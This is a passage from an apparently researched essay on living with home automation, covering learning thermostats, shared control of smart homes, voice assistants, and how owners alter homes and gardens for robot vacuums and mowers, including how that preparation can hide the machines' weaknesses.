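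A more cautious algorithm would have a different weakness. Suppose the thermostat moves only a fifth of the way towards each adjustment:

new setpoint = old setpoint + 0.2 × (adjustment − old setpoint)

Friday's exception then lowers the six o'clock setpoint from 25 °C to 24.4 °C. This error is much smaller, but people may never notice it, in which case it stays. And if the household wants 22 °C from now on, somebody has to turn the temperature down evening after evening. The schedule reaches 23.0 °C after five evenings and 22.3 °C after ten. Fast learning turns exceptions into habits, while slow learning makes the thermostat seem to ignore instructions. Yang and Newman heard both complaints. One participant called the thermostat "arrogant" because it did not hold an evening setting for the rest of the night.

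Making the thermostat learn faster or slower can't solve this, because it still can't detect whether a change is meant to last. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, so the software leaves it out of the schedule. They admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is temporary. For example, a weekend guest may end up staying for a month.

### Which mistakes people notice

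Auto-Away sometimes treated an occupied home as empty, for example when somebody was working in a room the sensor did not cover. People noticed this fairly soon. One man working at home in Arizona felt the house getting warmer and found it had reached about 27 °C. He reset the temperature and turned off Auto-Away, but he wasn't certain that turning it off had worked, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered him.

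The opposite mistake, treating an empty home as occupied, is much harder to catch because nobody is there to feel it. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy this way. In one, Auto-Away failed for several days during the hottest week before anybody noticed. A week after turning the feature off, the man in Arizona discovered that his air conditioning had been running all day while he was out. He regretted his decision but left Auto-Away off because he expected it to go wrong again, so he had to check for wasted cooling himself.

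Owners also found it hard to work out what had caused an error. When one household's Auto-Away rarely came on, the owner suspected that the thermostat had learned from him telling it too often that he was still at home. Some months later he decided instead that it was hanging in a bad place for detecting people.

### From close checking to exceptions

Many Nest owners checked the learned schedule for odd settings and used the app's Energy History, a record of when the heating or cooling had run and for how long. One man saw that his air conditioning ran for ten or more hours a day, raised the setting by one degree, and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours. Cooler weather may have helped, since one degree is a small change. Once they were happy with their schedule, though, most participants paid less attention to it and to the Energy History. Eight of the ten diary households had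 owned their Nest for less than three weeks when they began their diaries, so the diaries mainly cover the period when interest was highest.

Longer studies found the same decline. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018) followed 12 households for two years after researchers equipped them with do-it-yourself smart-home systems. At first people looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later they used phones or displays in the room and attended to the system only when something was going wrong, which the paper calls "management by exception". *The Catch(es) with Smart Home* (2017), by Jakobi, Ogonowski and colleagues, draws a similar lesson from 18 months with 14 households and recommends displays that can change as people's needs do.

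Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin (2017), in *Learning to live in a smart home*, followed ten households in Loughborough, England, for nine months, interviewing them before the equipment arrived, within two months of installation, and again after six to nine months. The homes received radiator thermostats for controlling each room separately, motion and window sensors, and plugs that could switch appliances remotely. These systems followed schedules and rules that people set themselves, so the trial is about supervising automated systems rather than ones that learn.

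Over time, most of the households checked their door and window sensors less often and made only small changes to their settings. One woman said the system just "pottles along in the background". But they also used less of the automation. Two households went back to controlling everything by hand, and the others generally settled on simple functions such as heating schedules. So they paid less attention partly because they had less to supervise, and had not necessarily come to trust the system.

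Some people did more supervising after they got a smart home than before. One Loughborough man used to set his heating and leave it for six months, until the clocks changed, but now adjusted it more often. More recently, *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people who each owned at least four smart devices, and interviewed eight of them. One interviewee, who had nearly 50 devices, still opened the app after turning on the heating to check that it had come on.

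Owners with limited time can sensibly attend only to exceptions, provided they find out about them. They notice some because they feel uncomfortable, but they need an alert to learn that the air conditioning is cooling an empty house. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* recommends that systems relate their reports to people's activities and routines instead of trying to be technically complete. A message that the heating ran for six hours while everyone was out would be more useful than a list of valve positions.

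### What overrides do to the promised savings

Makers sell these thermostats partly on the promise of lower bills. Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) attributes the expected savings mainly to changing the temperature while people are out or asleep. A later Nest white paper on an improved version of Auto-Schedule reports simulated savings of 19.5% on heating and 23.1% on cooling, but notes that actual savings will depend partly on how customers use the thermostat.

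Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, measured how smart thermostats affected energy use in real homes. They recruited 1,385 Californian households that were interested in a smart thermostat and offered a randomly chosen half a free one. The others kept the thermostat they had. Installers fitted the new thermostat in 73% of the homes offered one, and the analysis accounts for the homes where they did not. Over 18 months in 2012 and 2013, the smart thermostat reduced electricity use by an estimated 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, but neither estimate was statistically different from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas.

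The gas result is the stronger of the two. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for gas use runs from a saving of about 2% to an increase of nearly 6%, which rules out the predicted saving. The interval for electricity runs from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%, so a saving of 1.3% is still possible. Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model also rejects the electricity prediction, but these intervals don't seem to support that.

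Records from 372 of the thermostats suggest why the savings did not appear. The schedules people programmed were, on average, in line with official energy advice, but people overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with settings that used more energy.

By a rough calculation, overrides could cancel more than two fifths of the saving from a heating schedule. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, so a schedule that lowers the heating by 3 °C for eight hours a day saves 24 degree-hours. If people override it 1.7 times a day, and each override raises the temperature by 2 °C for three hours, they add back about 10 degree-hours.

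When Brandon and colleagues compared the control group only with households that chose efficient settings, they reproduced the engineers' predictions. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because people who choose frugal settings may be frugal with any thermostat. There is also no record of how the control group used its old thermostats. If those households already turned the heating down when they went out, the new device could save less energy, however people used it.

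Other research is more favourable. In *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a paper from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal agency, Kelsven and Weber report consistent savings in evaluations of smart thermostats. Brandon and colleagues reply that many such evaluations compare people who chose to buy one with people who did not. The better-designed studies they cite found savings of roughly 1% to 6%. Small savings in some homes are therefore plausible, but the evidence for the much larger advertised figures is weak. Part of the gap arises because makers quote savings as a share of heating and cooling, which is only part of a household's energy use.

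The thermostat in the Californian experiment followed a schedule its owner had programmed, so the results don't show what happens when a thermostat learns from overrides. A learning thermostat could in principle be worse, because it can repeat one evening's wasteful setting as part of its schedule. The man with the visiting daughter thought his Nest kept the house warm longer than he would have by hand. Another owner in the study by Yang and Newman wrote his schedule himself because he did not want the thermostat to learn from his family. He thought they set the temperature too high or too low and forgot to change it when they went out.

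An override can be a reasonable choice. People buy heating to be comfortable, and several Nest owners said comfort mattered more than saving energy. One man who woke up freezing turned up the heat from bed with a tablet, which probably used more energy. But easier control can also save energy. A woman in Texas had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of raising the temperature. The Nest let her raise it easily and adjust the air conditioning by phone when she was going to be out for hours.

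### Who decides in a shared home?

The person who installs a smart home usually decides how it works. *We Just Use What They Give Us*, a 2021 study based on an online survey and hour-long interviews, distinguishes "pilot users", who introduce new functions, from "passenger users", who live with them. It found this division common in homes with more than one person. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

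OsloMet's *The rise of digital housekeeping* (2024) describes Helene Teigen's research on connected homes in Norway, where one partner, usually the man, brings in the technology and the rest of the household has to learn to live with it. The men in her study regard setting up and repairing the technology as housework, while the women see it more as the man's hobby. Some men take their partner's wishes into account, for instance by keeping ordinary light switches alongside the app and voice control.

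In the Loughborough trial, one person, usually a man, had generally pushed for the household to join, but he did not always become the main user. The main user tended to be whoever was at home most, even if they described themselves as a technophobe. In only five of the ten households was the main user also the most technically able person. Hargreaves and colleagues found that use also depended on which device the controls were on. One woman made only partial use of the system because the full program was on her husband's laptop. Another ignored the equipment until she had an app on her own phone, and then checked it almost every day.

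The person most likely to notice that a room is too cold may not be able to change the rule that made it cold. Some products impose this limit. A man interviewed by Zaidi and colleagues said his wife could not change the routines he created in one manufacturer's app because the app tied them to his account.

Two people who can both change the settings may work against each other. In one Loughborough home, Louise switched a device to manual and changed it, and her husband Henry then went online and changed it back, neither knowing what the other was doing. They argued about it and eventually gave up the system. Louise wondered how an entire family would manage and who would be in charge, which is close to the title question of *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019), a paper on smart homes with several users. She also complained that the computer overrode what people wanted in a room.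 Some of those overrides may have been Henry's, but she had no way to tell. A thermostat that learned from both of them would have recorded their disagreements as one household's habits.

Aagaard (2022) argues that running the technology creates a new point of control in the home and may reinforce existing imbalances of power. Zeng (2017) describes an extreme case in which the system's administrator could use it to spy on other residents or lock them out. These are warnings about what the technology allows, not evidence of how often it happens. One Loughborough participant said her mother joked that her parents, who already couldn't use the television, would soon be unable to use the whole house. Zeng recommends putting physical controls on devices, which would also help visitors and children, who may have no account or app.

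### Voice assistants

Voice control lets people give instructions without an app, but it adds another possible point of failure. About half of the 43 people surveyed by Zaidi and colleagues used voice commands, and a third used routines, which operate several devices together. Almost two thirds had had a device fail to work as intended. A third reported connection problems, 23% reported misunderstood voice commands, and 21% reported devices that did not carry out the right task. Because the sample is small (23% is about ten people), these figures are more useful for identifying common problems than for measuring how common they are.

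People easily notice when a lamp stays off but not when the heating does, so one owner with nearly 50 devices checked the app. When something failed, interviewees often checked the central app or assistant first, then the manufacturer's app, and finally the device itself. Half of the survey respondents had restarted a device, 36% had restarted or reconnected its internet connection, and only 12% had contacted technical support. Earlier, Vermeulen (2019) reported that people found smart speakers difficult to understand and control, for instance when connected to other systems. OsloMet notes that an assistant set up by one partner may misunderstand the other.

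Zaidi and colleagues interviewed people between September 2023 and March 2024, before Amazon launched Alexa+ and Google launched Gemini for Home, their home assistants built on language models. The failures in the study therefore come from older systems, and the newer assistants may fail less often or in different ways. Owners may also benefit from being able to explain what they want. An owner could ask for 22 °C for tonight only, because a guest is staying, which is information the first Nest could not record.

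This would help only if the assistant passed the time limit on to the thermostat correctly. A spoken confirmation is weak evidence, because it shows how the assistant interpreted the request, not necessarily what the thermostat will do tomorrow. To check, the owner would have to look at the thermostat's own schedule or wait until the next evening. Researchers could measure how often such requests go wrong by comparing what people asked for with what the device did over several weeks. In a similar study in 2012, Yang and Newman compared people's diaries with weekly screenshots of the schedules their thermostats had learned.

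## How do people prepare and alter their homes for the machine?

A thermostat stays on the wall, and installing one changes little else in the house. Robot vacuums and mowers have to get past objects on the floor or lawn, so their owners clear the way. This work includes pre-cleaning before each run and one-time home modification. Owners also put up barriers to keep the machine out of places where it has problems.

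Owners deal with tasselled and long-pile rugs in several ways. In Atlanta, Sung and colleagues saw people fold up their rugs before every run or cut the tassels off. Among the enthusiasts Sung and colleagues interviewed in 2007, one taped down all the tassels each time the robot ran, and another threw out a shag rug because its long pile kept catching in the brushes. A Swiss woman who ran her robot only in the kitchen left her Persian carpets as they were.

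### Clearing the floor before each run

By the sixth month, the Atlanta households were in the habit of folding rugs and putting cables away before they started the robot. For all six months, the Swiss man who ran his robot while he was at work put his chairs away and lifted his coffee table onto the sofa. In Schneiders and colleagues' study of Danish homes with newer machines, one household began walking through the house each morning to pick things up.

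One such round is not much work, but almost all the Danish households cleaned far more often than before, some daily, so they also had to clear the floor more often. Most had expected to spend some time setting the machine up, but some were surprised at how often they had to do the other jobs.

The need for preparation also limits the usefulness of a phone app. An owner can start a vacuum from the office, but someone has to have cleared the floor first. One owner with three young children at home never started the robot while out, being unsure what was still on the floor. If the robot sucked something up in a child's bedroom, it would stop and the run would be wasted. Another owner started a robot remotely with cables and a bag still under the desk, and got an error message.

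Some people welcomed the tidying. One of the 2007 enthusiasts said his children now put their toys away before bed of their own accord, because they knew the Roomba would clean early in the morning. Most people in the Swiss study told Fink and colleagues that the robot made them notice their clutter and encouraged them to tidy up. Not all of this tidying is a burden of owning the machine, since people had wanted to do some of it anyway.

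### Changes that last

Many lasting changes are small. In Atlanta, people put a book under a lamp so the robot would stop getting stuck on it. Danish owners clipped cables up off the floor. A family of six near Lausanne bought covers for their television and games console cables and spent quite some time fitting them. The mother said the cables had annoyed her for a long time. The woman with the Persian carpets had kept stacks of magazines and newspapers in her living room for more than two years, and finally moved them after watching the robot repeatedly bump into them.

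Other changes took more work or money. Danish owners removed the thresholds between rooms and fixed furniture to the walls. One bought longer legs for a couch to raise it above what the owner called "the magical 10cm threshold". Another household designed feet for a pair of speakers so that the robot would not scratch them. An enthusiast in 2007 replaced a refrigerator with one the Roomba could fit under, although the old one may have been due for replacement anyway.

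A few people chose or built a home to suit the robot. One Danish owner had designed a new house with a robot in mind. A couple who had borrowed a robot vacuum for ten days during the study began checking thresholds and small corners when they viewed flats. They signed a lease on one where a robot could get around.

Every Danish household had at least one robot from 2017 or later, so owners were still making such changes well after the original Roomba studies. This is unsurprising, because a robot can map a threshold and still be unable to cross it. The sample probably exaggerates how common the bigger projects are, because it likely included an unusual number of hobbyists.

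Whether a lasting change is worth making depends on how often the robot runs. Suppose an owner spends three hours fitting cable clips and longer sofa legs, and this cuts the preparation from five minutes a run to two. The owner recovers the three hours after 180 / 3 = 60 runs, which takes 12 weeks at five runs a week but more than a year at one. An owner still deciding whether to keep the robot has good reason to keep folding the rug before each run instead of making lasting changes.

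The charging dock can also be hard to plug in. In three of the nine Swiss homes, the living room had too few sockets, and in two of those the sockets were too high for the cable to reach a dock on the floor. Fink and colleagues say this made it harder for people to fit the robot into their routine.

Few owners alter the machine instead of the home. In the 2008 survey by Sung and colleagues, only 21 of the 379 respondents had hacked their robot, some by adding height sensors to stop their Roomba getting stuck in low spaces. Unlike raising a chair, adding a sensor takes some knowledge of electronics.

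### Boxes, chairs and closed doors

In Forlizzi and DiSalvo's Pittsburgh study, only one family used the infrared "virtual walls" that came with the Roomba to close off doorways. Others blocked the robot's way with boxes and chairs, and households in Atlanta also used everyday objects, including toy cars. Some people in Switzerland had difficulty with the infrared units. A chair needs no batteries, and anybody can see whether it is in the right place, whereas the owner has to send the robot towards an invisible beam to check it.

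The building can act as a barrier. Two of the Swiss homes had door sills that the robot could not cross. A woman in one home saw this as an advantage because the sill kept the robot in the kitchen, but the family in the other found that it made the robot less useful. A Danish owner whose vacuum could drive into the bathroom but not out again shut the door before each run.

When barriers keep the robot off part of the floor, a person has to clean that part. Danish households that did not alter their homes either carried the robot from place to place or cleaned by hand the parts it could not reach. In Atlanta, people often ran the robot in one room at a time.

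Software can replace barriers more easily than it can replace other changes to the home. A no-go zone on a map keeps the machine out of an area just as a row of chairs would, but people can still walk through it.

### How many owners alter their homes?

Of the 30 enthusiasts in the 2007 study, 27 had changed something in their home for the Roomba, compared with 180 of 379 respondents, just under half, in the 2008 survey. The gap is much too large to be chance, and the difference in samples explains much of it. Sung and colleagues had picked the enthusiasts for their attachment to their robots, whereas the survey drew in a wider range of owners. The method may matter too, because people who would mention lifting a cable off the floor in an interview may not think of it as modifying their home when they fill in a questionnaire.

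The survey's 48% is the better guide to ordinary owners at the time, but it is rough. It could be too low for people who kept their robot for years, since many respondents had only just started using theirs. People who refused to rearrange their homes may also have given up on the robot and been missing from the sample, in which case the figure could be too high for all buyers.

Technical people were more likely to make changes. About 55% of the respondents who described themselves as technical altered their homes (101 of 182), compared with about 40% of the others (79 people). They may have been better at predicting what would trap a robot, or they may just have enjoyed the project.

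About 30% of the owners who changed their homes for the robot started before it arrived. This surprised Sung and colleagues, because these owners had not yet seen what would give the robot trouble in their own homes. But 188 respondents got their first Roomba partly through a demonstration, a recommendation, a gift or some other experience of one, so some of them had probably seen a robot get stuck in someone else's home.

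Fink and colleagues report, without giving a count, that households in Switzerland made a variety of changes, mostly in the first two weeks, but generally did not like having to make them. Some refused to move the carpets that caused trouble. Their reluctance is understandable, since they had received the robot for a study instead of buying it.

### Finding out what to change

Owners mostly learned what to change by trial and error. Many of the 2007 enthusiasts followed the Roomba on its first runs to see where it got caught, and made changes there. In Atlanta, accidents such as the broken mirror often prompted changes. The Swiss man with the coffee table dealt with each trap after coming home to a stuck robot, and made his flat "Roomba-safe" within a week.

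Daily runs help explain why this took only a week. A failed run normally reveals only one problem, because the robot stops at the first thing that traps it. If its path is partly random, it may also miss a trap altogether. If a lamp base catches the robot in one run out of five, the chance that the owner hasn't discovered the problem is 64% after two runs and about 21% (0.8⁷) after seven. An owner who used the robot twice a week would therefore need much longer to find the same traps.

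What an owner learns this way applies only to that home. One enthusiast took his Roomba to his parents' house soon after buying it and became very protective of it, because so many things there could jam or trap it.

It also applies only as long as the home stays the same, which is harder to ensure when several people live there. Fink and colleagues found that people living alone could adjust their space more easily, while people sharing a home all had to agree to changes such as putting a rug away. A man living alone can leave his coffee table on the sofa while he is at work, but in a family somebody may want to sit there. Even if everyone agrees to keep the floor clear, a child can drop a toy soon after someone has tidied up.

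People who share a home can still adopt a robot successfully. Two of the three Swiss households that adopted the robot permanently were families of five and six, and the family of six was the one that bought the cable covers. In many of the enthusiasts' homes, other people helped the person in charge of the Roomba pick things up.

### Gardens for robot mowers

Changes for robot mowers can be more drastic. All 13 mower owners in the Danish study had altered their gardens. Their changes included sinking trampolines into the ground, removing flower beds and putting up fences to stop the mower driving into a lake. One owner tiled a narrow passage where the mower kept getting stuck, so that it no longer had to go there. Another replaced the grass in front of the house and along one side with stones and tiles, to get rid of the manual mower completely. In one garden where somebody forgot to clear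 the lawn, the mower destroyed a towel and had to be freed.

Verne (2017), in *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming*, describes how such changes built up over three summers with a robot mower in her own garden in Norway, from 2014 to 2016. According to the advertising, the machine worked best in a plain, square garden with few obstacles and could not manage slopes of more than 20%. Verne liked a varied garden, and she knew parts of hers were steeper than that. She and her husband laid a boundary wire around the lawn to mark where the mower should turn, and a guide wire to lead it back to its charging station. The mower soon began stopping often on the slope with an error message.

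| In the way | Problem | What the household did |
|---|---|---|
| Tree stump at the top of the slope | Made it harder for the mower to reach the level part of the garden | Ground out the stump, cleared the debris by hand and sowed new grass |
| Garden hose | Too thin to act as an obstacle, so the blades could cut it | Kept the sprinkler off the lawn while the mower was running |
| Trampoline | Its metal foot damaged the blades | Used it less, and moved it often so that the mower could reach the grass underneath |
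| Fallen apples | Jammed between the blades | Picked them up before work, after work and, if possible, before bed |
| Tents on trial for a holiday | The mower might cut the fabric or ropes | Switched the mower off until the trials were over |
| Heavy rain | The veranda gave the charging station too little shelter | Improvised covers until they could build it a small house |

Removing the stump was a big job, but they had to do it only once. The apples kept falling all season, and Verne found that routines like clearing them were much more work than she had expected. They were still worth doing, because a stopped mower stayed where it was until somebody entered its code. That took her about two minutes if she was at home, but the mower lost several hours if she was at work. It stopped particularly often when the grass was wet from rain or dew.

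*A Framework on Division of Work Tasks between Humans and Robots* (2020) mentions a scheme by Soma and colleagues that sorts the help people give a robot by whether it comes before, during or after the robot's work. Owners who pick up apples before breakfast are helping the mower before its run instead of during it. The household may not save any time overall, but it can choose when to do the work, and the mower keeps going while everyone is out.

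Verne's taste in gardens changed as well. She had planned to put flower pots on the stump. Later, she thought about removing some stone steps because the mower could not get down them to a small patch of lawn, and she no longer found them charming. At times she felt she was working for the mower and spending more time on it than on her plants. Her account shows how a garden can come to suit a mower, but she is only one gardener, and also a researcher, so it does not show how often this happens. The Danish results suggest she was not unusual. Many newer mowers use satellite positioning instead of a boundary wire, so owners do not have to lay wire, but they still have to deal with the apples.

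Robot mowers also affect what can grow. *Eyes on the Grass* (2025) argues that they cut so regularly that the grass stays the same height across the whole lawn and other plants cannot re-establish themselves. The manufacturer Husqvarna offers a "Rewilding Mode" that leaves a fixed share of the lawn uncut, typically 10%. The paper proposes adding a camera and image-recognition software that assess the plants ahead of the mower and turn the blades on or off to suit them.

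### Designing spaces for robots

Elara and colleagues turned what owners had been improvising into a design method. Schneiders and colleagues summarise its aim as moving from "designing robots" to "designing for robots", following four principles: observability, accessibility, activity and safety. Several of the problems described above fit these principles. For example, a hose that a mower cannot detect is an observability problem, and a low sofa is an accessibility problem.

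Such principles would be most useful to people who design buildings and furniture, because a builder can leave out thresholds at little cost, while an owner has to remove them one by one. Removing thresholds also helps anyone with a wheelchair or a pushchair, but removing a flower bed seems to help only with the mowing.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "enveloping" for fitting an environment to what a machine can do. The term comes from industrial robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space in which it can work. A dishwasher, for example, only has to spray hot water because the dishes sit in racks inside a closed box. It could not wash them at a kitchen sink. Verne similarly concludes from her garden that surroundings rarely meet all of a computer's requirements, so people remove or change whatever is too complicated for it.

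A dishwasher's manufacturer builds its envelope and sells it as part of the machine, but the owner of a robot vacuum has to make one out of rooms that people live in, and restore it whenever somebody leaves a sock on the floor. Enveloping can also mask failures.

Owners can decide how much to alter their homes, though they may not always know why they are doing it. Verne wondered whether she and her husband were improving the garden for the mower or using the mower to make themselves tidy an unruly garden, and she found no clear answer. She had been growing a sapling to replace the stump, in a spot the mower often passed on its way up the slope. As she came to care more about the mower running smoothly, she felt less inclined to protect the sapling, but it was still growing when she wrote the paper.

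## Does preparing the home hide the machine's failures?

Once an Atlanta household had put a book under its lamp, its Roomba stopped getting stuck there. The robot had not become any better at dealing with lamps, but anybody who saw only the later runs might have thought so. The general argument about masked failures goes like this:

1. Owners remove the things that defeat the machine.
2. The machine then finishes most of its runs.
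3. People give the machine the credit.
4. When the preparation stops, or the machine goes somewhere new, the weakness comes back and catches them out.

Plenty of evidence shows that owners remove obstacles. About half of the owners surveyed in 2008 had altered their homes, and all 13 mower owners in the Danish study had altered their gardens. The rest of the argument is harder to establish.

### Two robots with the same record

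An invented example shows why a good record can mislead. Suppose a fragile robot vacuum finishes 95% of its runs in prepared rooms and 50% in unprepared ones, and the household prepares the rooms before 90% of runs. The share of runs it finishes is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 85.5% + 5% = 90.5%

A sturdy robot that finishes 90.5% of its runs whether or not anybody has tidied up would have exactly the same record.

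| Share of runs with preparation | Fragile robot finishes | Sturdy robot finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| None | 50% | 90.5% |

A household that always tidied up would rate the fragile robot above the sturdy one. If it then stopped tidying but still ran the fragile robot every day, its failed runs would rise from one or two a month to about 15.

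An owner who prepares before 90% of runs could in principle work this out, because more than half of the fragile robot's failures come from the few runs without preparation. But a month of daily use includes only three such runs, all three succeed in one month out of eight (0.5³ = 12.5%), and few people keep that sort of tally. The manufacturer would find it even harder, because counting completed runs through the app would give 90.5% for both robots. To tell them apart, it would need to know the state of the floor before each run.

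### What preparation achieves

Owners have little doubt that preparation works. Zengin (2026), in *Interventions and Expectations of Robot Vacuum Cleaner Users Towards Interior Components*, interviewed 16 people in Turkey who had used a robot vacuum for at least six months. The interviews date from 2021 and some of the machines could map the home, which makes the interviews a useful check on the older Roomba studies. One household stacked wooden coasters under the legs of a bed where the robot kept getting stuck. Another had a carpenter change a bed's legs, and a third folded its carpet fringes underneath and glued them down. All three said the robot now cleaned these places without trouble.

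These are owners' accounts, given in video calls of about 20 minutes, and Zengin did not see the homes. None of the household studies measured masking directly. To do so, researchers would have to run a machine in the same home with and without preparation, and compare the results with what the owner believed. *Design principles for robot inclusive spaces* (Elara, Rojas and Chua, 2014) reports validating principles for robot-friendly rooms, using a Roomba as the case. Such studies can show how much a room's design helps a robot, but measuring masking also requires knowing what owners think would happen without that help.

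An owner could run the experiment fairly easily by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to tidy up before the run. At the rates in the example, 40 days would give about 19 finished runs out of 20 with tidying and 10 out of 20 without, a gap much too large to put down to luck. If the owner had guessed both figures beforehand, the difference between the guesses and the results would show how much of the machine's weakness tidying had hidden.

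### Who gets the credit?

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper on more capable robots, credits the design of the product, saying that robot vacuums "work reliably because their task is fixed". A fixed task helps, but the state of the floor changes from day to day, and the explanation leaves out the people who clear it.

The Atlanta owners who thought early accidents happened because the robot was still learning could easily have made a similar mistake, since they were folding up rugs and blocking off trouble spots at the same time. These changes should have made accidents rarer, just as learning would have, so the owners would have seen nothing to contradict their belief. Sung and colleagues don't report how owners later explained the improvement, so it is not clear how many went on believing the robot had learned.

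The Swiss households judged the machine much less generously. In *Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem* (2014), Vaussard, Fink and colleagues report that eight of the nine described the Roomba's path as "stupid" and "not understandable", and only one family enjoyed its unpredictability. The eight blamed the machine for what they saw, but they were too harsh in one respect, because a random path covers a room better than it appears to.

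Owners can also make a machine look worse than it is. Most of the Swiss households unplugged the charging station between runs to save electricity, which stops a programmable robot from starting on schedule. This did save some electricity, since the robots that Vaussard and colleagues tested drew between 3.2 and 8.1 watts while fully charged on their stations. But a robot seems less autonomous than it could be when somebody has to plug in its station and start it.

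Owners in Turkey sometimes gave their robots generous credit. The owner who broke out a bathroom threshold said the robot could now get in and clean "on its own". Another couldn't run the vacuum while away because it got stuck under the bed, and blamed the furniture for keeping it from its potential. The woman with coasters under her bed said the robot could "go in and out everywhere", though she may have meant everywhere in the bedroom. A threshold kept it out of her bathroom, and a dark blue carpet caused it so much trouble that she kept the kitchen door shut.

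All three could still say exactly what had stopped the robot. Preparation is unlikely to hide the machine's failures from the person who does it, at least while it still takes some thought. By the sixth month in Atlanta it had become a habit, and in their paper on the study's methods, Sung and colleagues describe how hard it was to ask people about routines they were no longer fully conscious of. Other people in the home may never have known about the work. If one person picks up the toys at breakfast and another starts the vacuum from the office, the second can honestly say that the vacuum needs no help.

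People thinking of buying a robot see even less of the preparation. In the 2008 survey, Sung and colleagues found that 217 of the 379 owners had demonstrated their Roomba to others. Many of these demonstrations must have taken place in homes already arranged for the robot. Many respondents had acquired their own first Roomba partly through word of mouth, so the next buyer could remain unaware of a weakness that owners know about.

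### When the help stops

The best example of a change of surroundings is the enthusiast who became protective of his Roomba at his parents' home. Having prepared his own home, he knew what to look for, so the robot's weaknesses were not hidden from him. But Sung and colleagues report that he brought it so his parents could see whether they wanted one. Because he was anxiously guarding it, they may have got a more favourable impression of how it would manage alone.

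Owners can also stop helping the machine because their own circumstances change. One woman in Zengin's study had a coffee table with C-shaped legs that trapped the robot every time. She was pregnant and couldn't always lift the table out of the way, so she preferred not to have the robot clean the living room.

This matters most for people who buy a robot because housework is physically hard for them. In the 2008 survey, 44 people gave working around physical difficulties as a reason for getting their first Roomba, and participants with disabilities in Atlanta hoped to rely less on others for clean floors. Somebody who can't bend down to pick up a cable has to run the robot in an unprepared room, where a fragile robot works poorly. They may still need another person, now to clear the floor instead of to vacuum it, and they wouldn't learn this from a demonstration in a friend's tidy home.

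### Failures that owners still see

Preparing the home hides only the failures it prevents. A removed threshold can no longer stop the robot, but dirt the robot misses stays on the floor. Most owners surveyed in 2008 saw enough missed dirt to do some vacuuming themselves.

| Extra vacuuming by hand | Number of owners | Average satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 45 | 3.63 |
| Occasionally | 136 | 4.54 |
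| Rarely | 58 | 5.13 |
| Never | 135 | 4.96 |

People who always vacuumed by hand gave low ratings, which suggests that owners do notice what the machine does badly. One respondent vacuumed every week because the fine dust that the Roomba left on the carpet set off allergies. Pet owners tended to do more extra cleaning because the suction was too weak for the hair.

The people who never vacuumed by hand were slightly less satisfied than those who rarely did. If satisfaction depended only on how much dirt the robot left, they should have been the most satisfied. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but some of them may not have minded a little dirt. They made up more than a third of the sample, and a decline in cleaning quality could go unnoticed longest in their homes.

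The Turkish owners also found many failures that preparation had not solved. Their robots got caught under low radiators, tangled in thin rugs and wedged between the legs of kitchen chairs. Carrying the robot over a threshold disrupted its map, and making another took a long time, so some households cleaned their enclosed balconies themselves. One person ran the robot only when at home because it always got stuck under the radiators, and allowed three hours for the whole house. Phone alerts made some of these failures more obvious than with an early Roomba, which could get stuck in an empty house without anybody knowing until the evening.

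When a household stops using a robot in a difficult room, the failure is visible at the time, but the robot's completion rate rises afterwards. Suppose the fragile robot makes half its runs in rooms where it finishes 95% of them and half in rooms where it finishes 50%. Its overall completion rate is 72.5%. If the household stops using it in the difficult rooms, the rate rises to 95%, although the robot is no better.

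The Atlanta household that cut its Roomba's territory from three floors to the busiest rooms may have had a similar experience. It was one of the keener households in the study, taking the robot on holiday and running it on a pool table for fun. After six months, a family member said they switched it on when leaving home and "when you come back, the house is clean", although the robot was by then cleaning only part of the house. But the family had seen the whole-house plan fail, or had at least chosen to drop it, so the remark may only mean that the rooms they cared about were clean. It is also sensible to use the robot where most of the dirt collects.

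Some people won't prepare the floor. One man in Atlanta said before the robot arrived that he would rather not use it if he had to clear wires out of its way, and he stopped after a few trials because he had to pick up clutter first. He saw the weakness clearly, but when people like him stop, their failed runs no longer enter the record, which then comes mostly from households willing to tidy up.

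### Seven robots in a test flat

Laboratory tests can measure weaknesses that owners have trouble judging. Vaussard and colleagues tested seven robot vacuums costing between $250 and $600. Three moved partly at random, three found their position with a camera pointed at the ceiling, and one used a laser scanner. To test navigation, the researchers built a two-room flat of 15.5 square metres with a concrete floor and filmed each robot from above over five to eleven runs. To test cleaning, they scattered 15 grams of flour, fine sand and wood shavings over a square metre of floor, let the robot clean for up to seven and a half minutes, and weighed what it had collected.

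On smooth concrete, most of the robots picked up about 90% of the mixture, compared with more than 98% for an ordinary vacuum cleaner. On short-pile carpet, every robot picked up less than 35%. None could clean a long-pile carpet, because their undersides were too close to the floor. The robots were on sale more than a decade ago, so these figures can't be used to judge the suction of current models.

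The Swiss households, which had Roombas, disagreed about how well the robot cleaned carpet, tiles and parquet, but all noticed that it struggled where one type of floor met another, for instance by dropping dirt as it drove onto a carpet. In Atlanta, people thought their carpets looked cleaner after a few weeks. A robot that does poorly in laboratory tests can still satisfy its owners if it runs often. If each run removes 35% of the dirt still on a carpet and no new dirt arrives, about 12% is left after five runs (0.65⁵). This is optimistic, because real carpets keep getting dirty and ground-in sand is harder to remove than loose sand. But daily runs can make up for weak cleaning, so an owner could be satisfied without noticing how little each run removes, even if nobody prepares the carpet.

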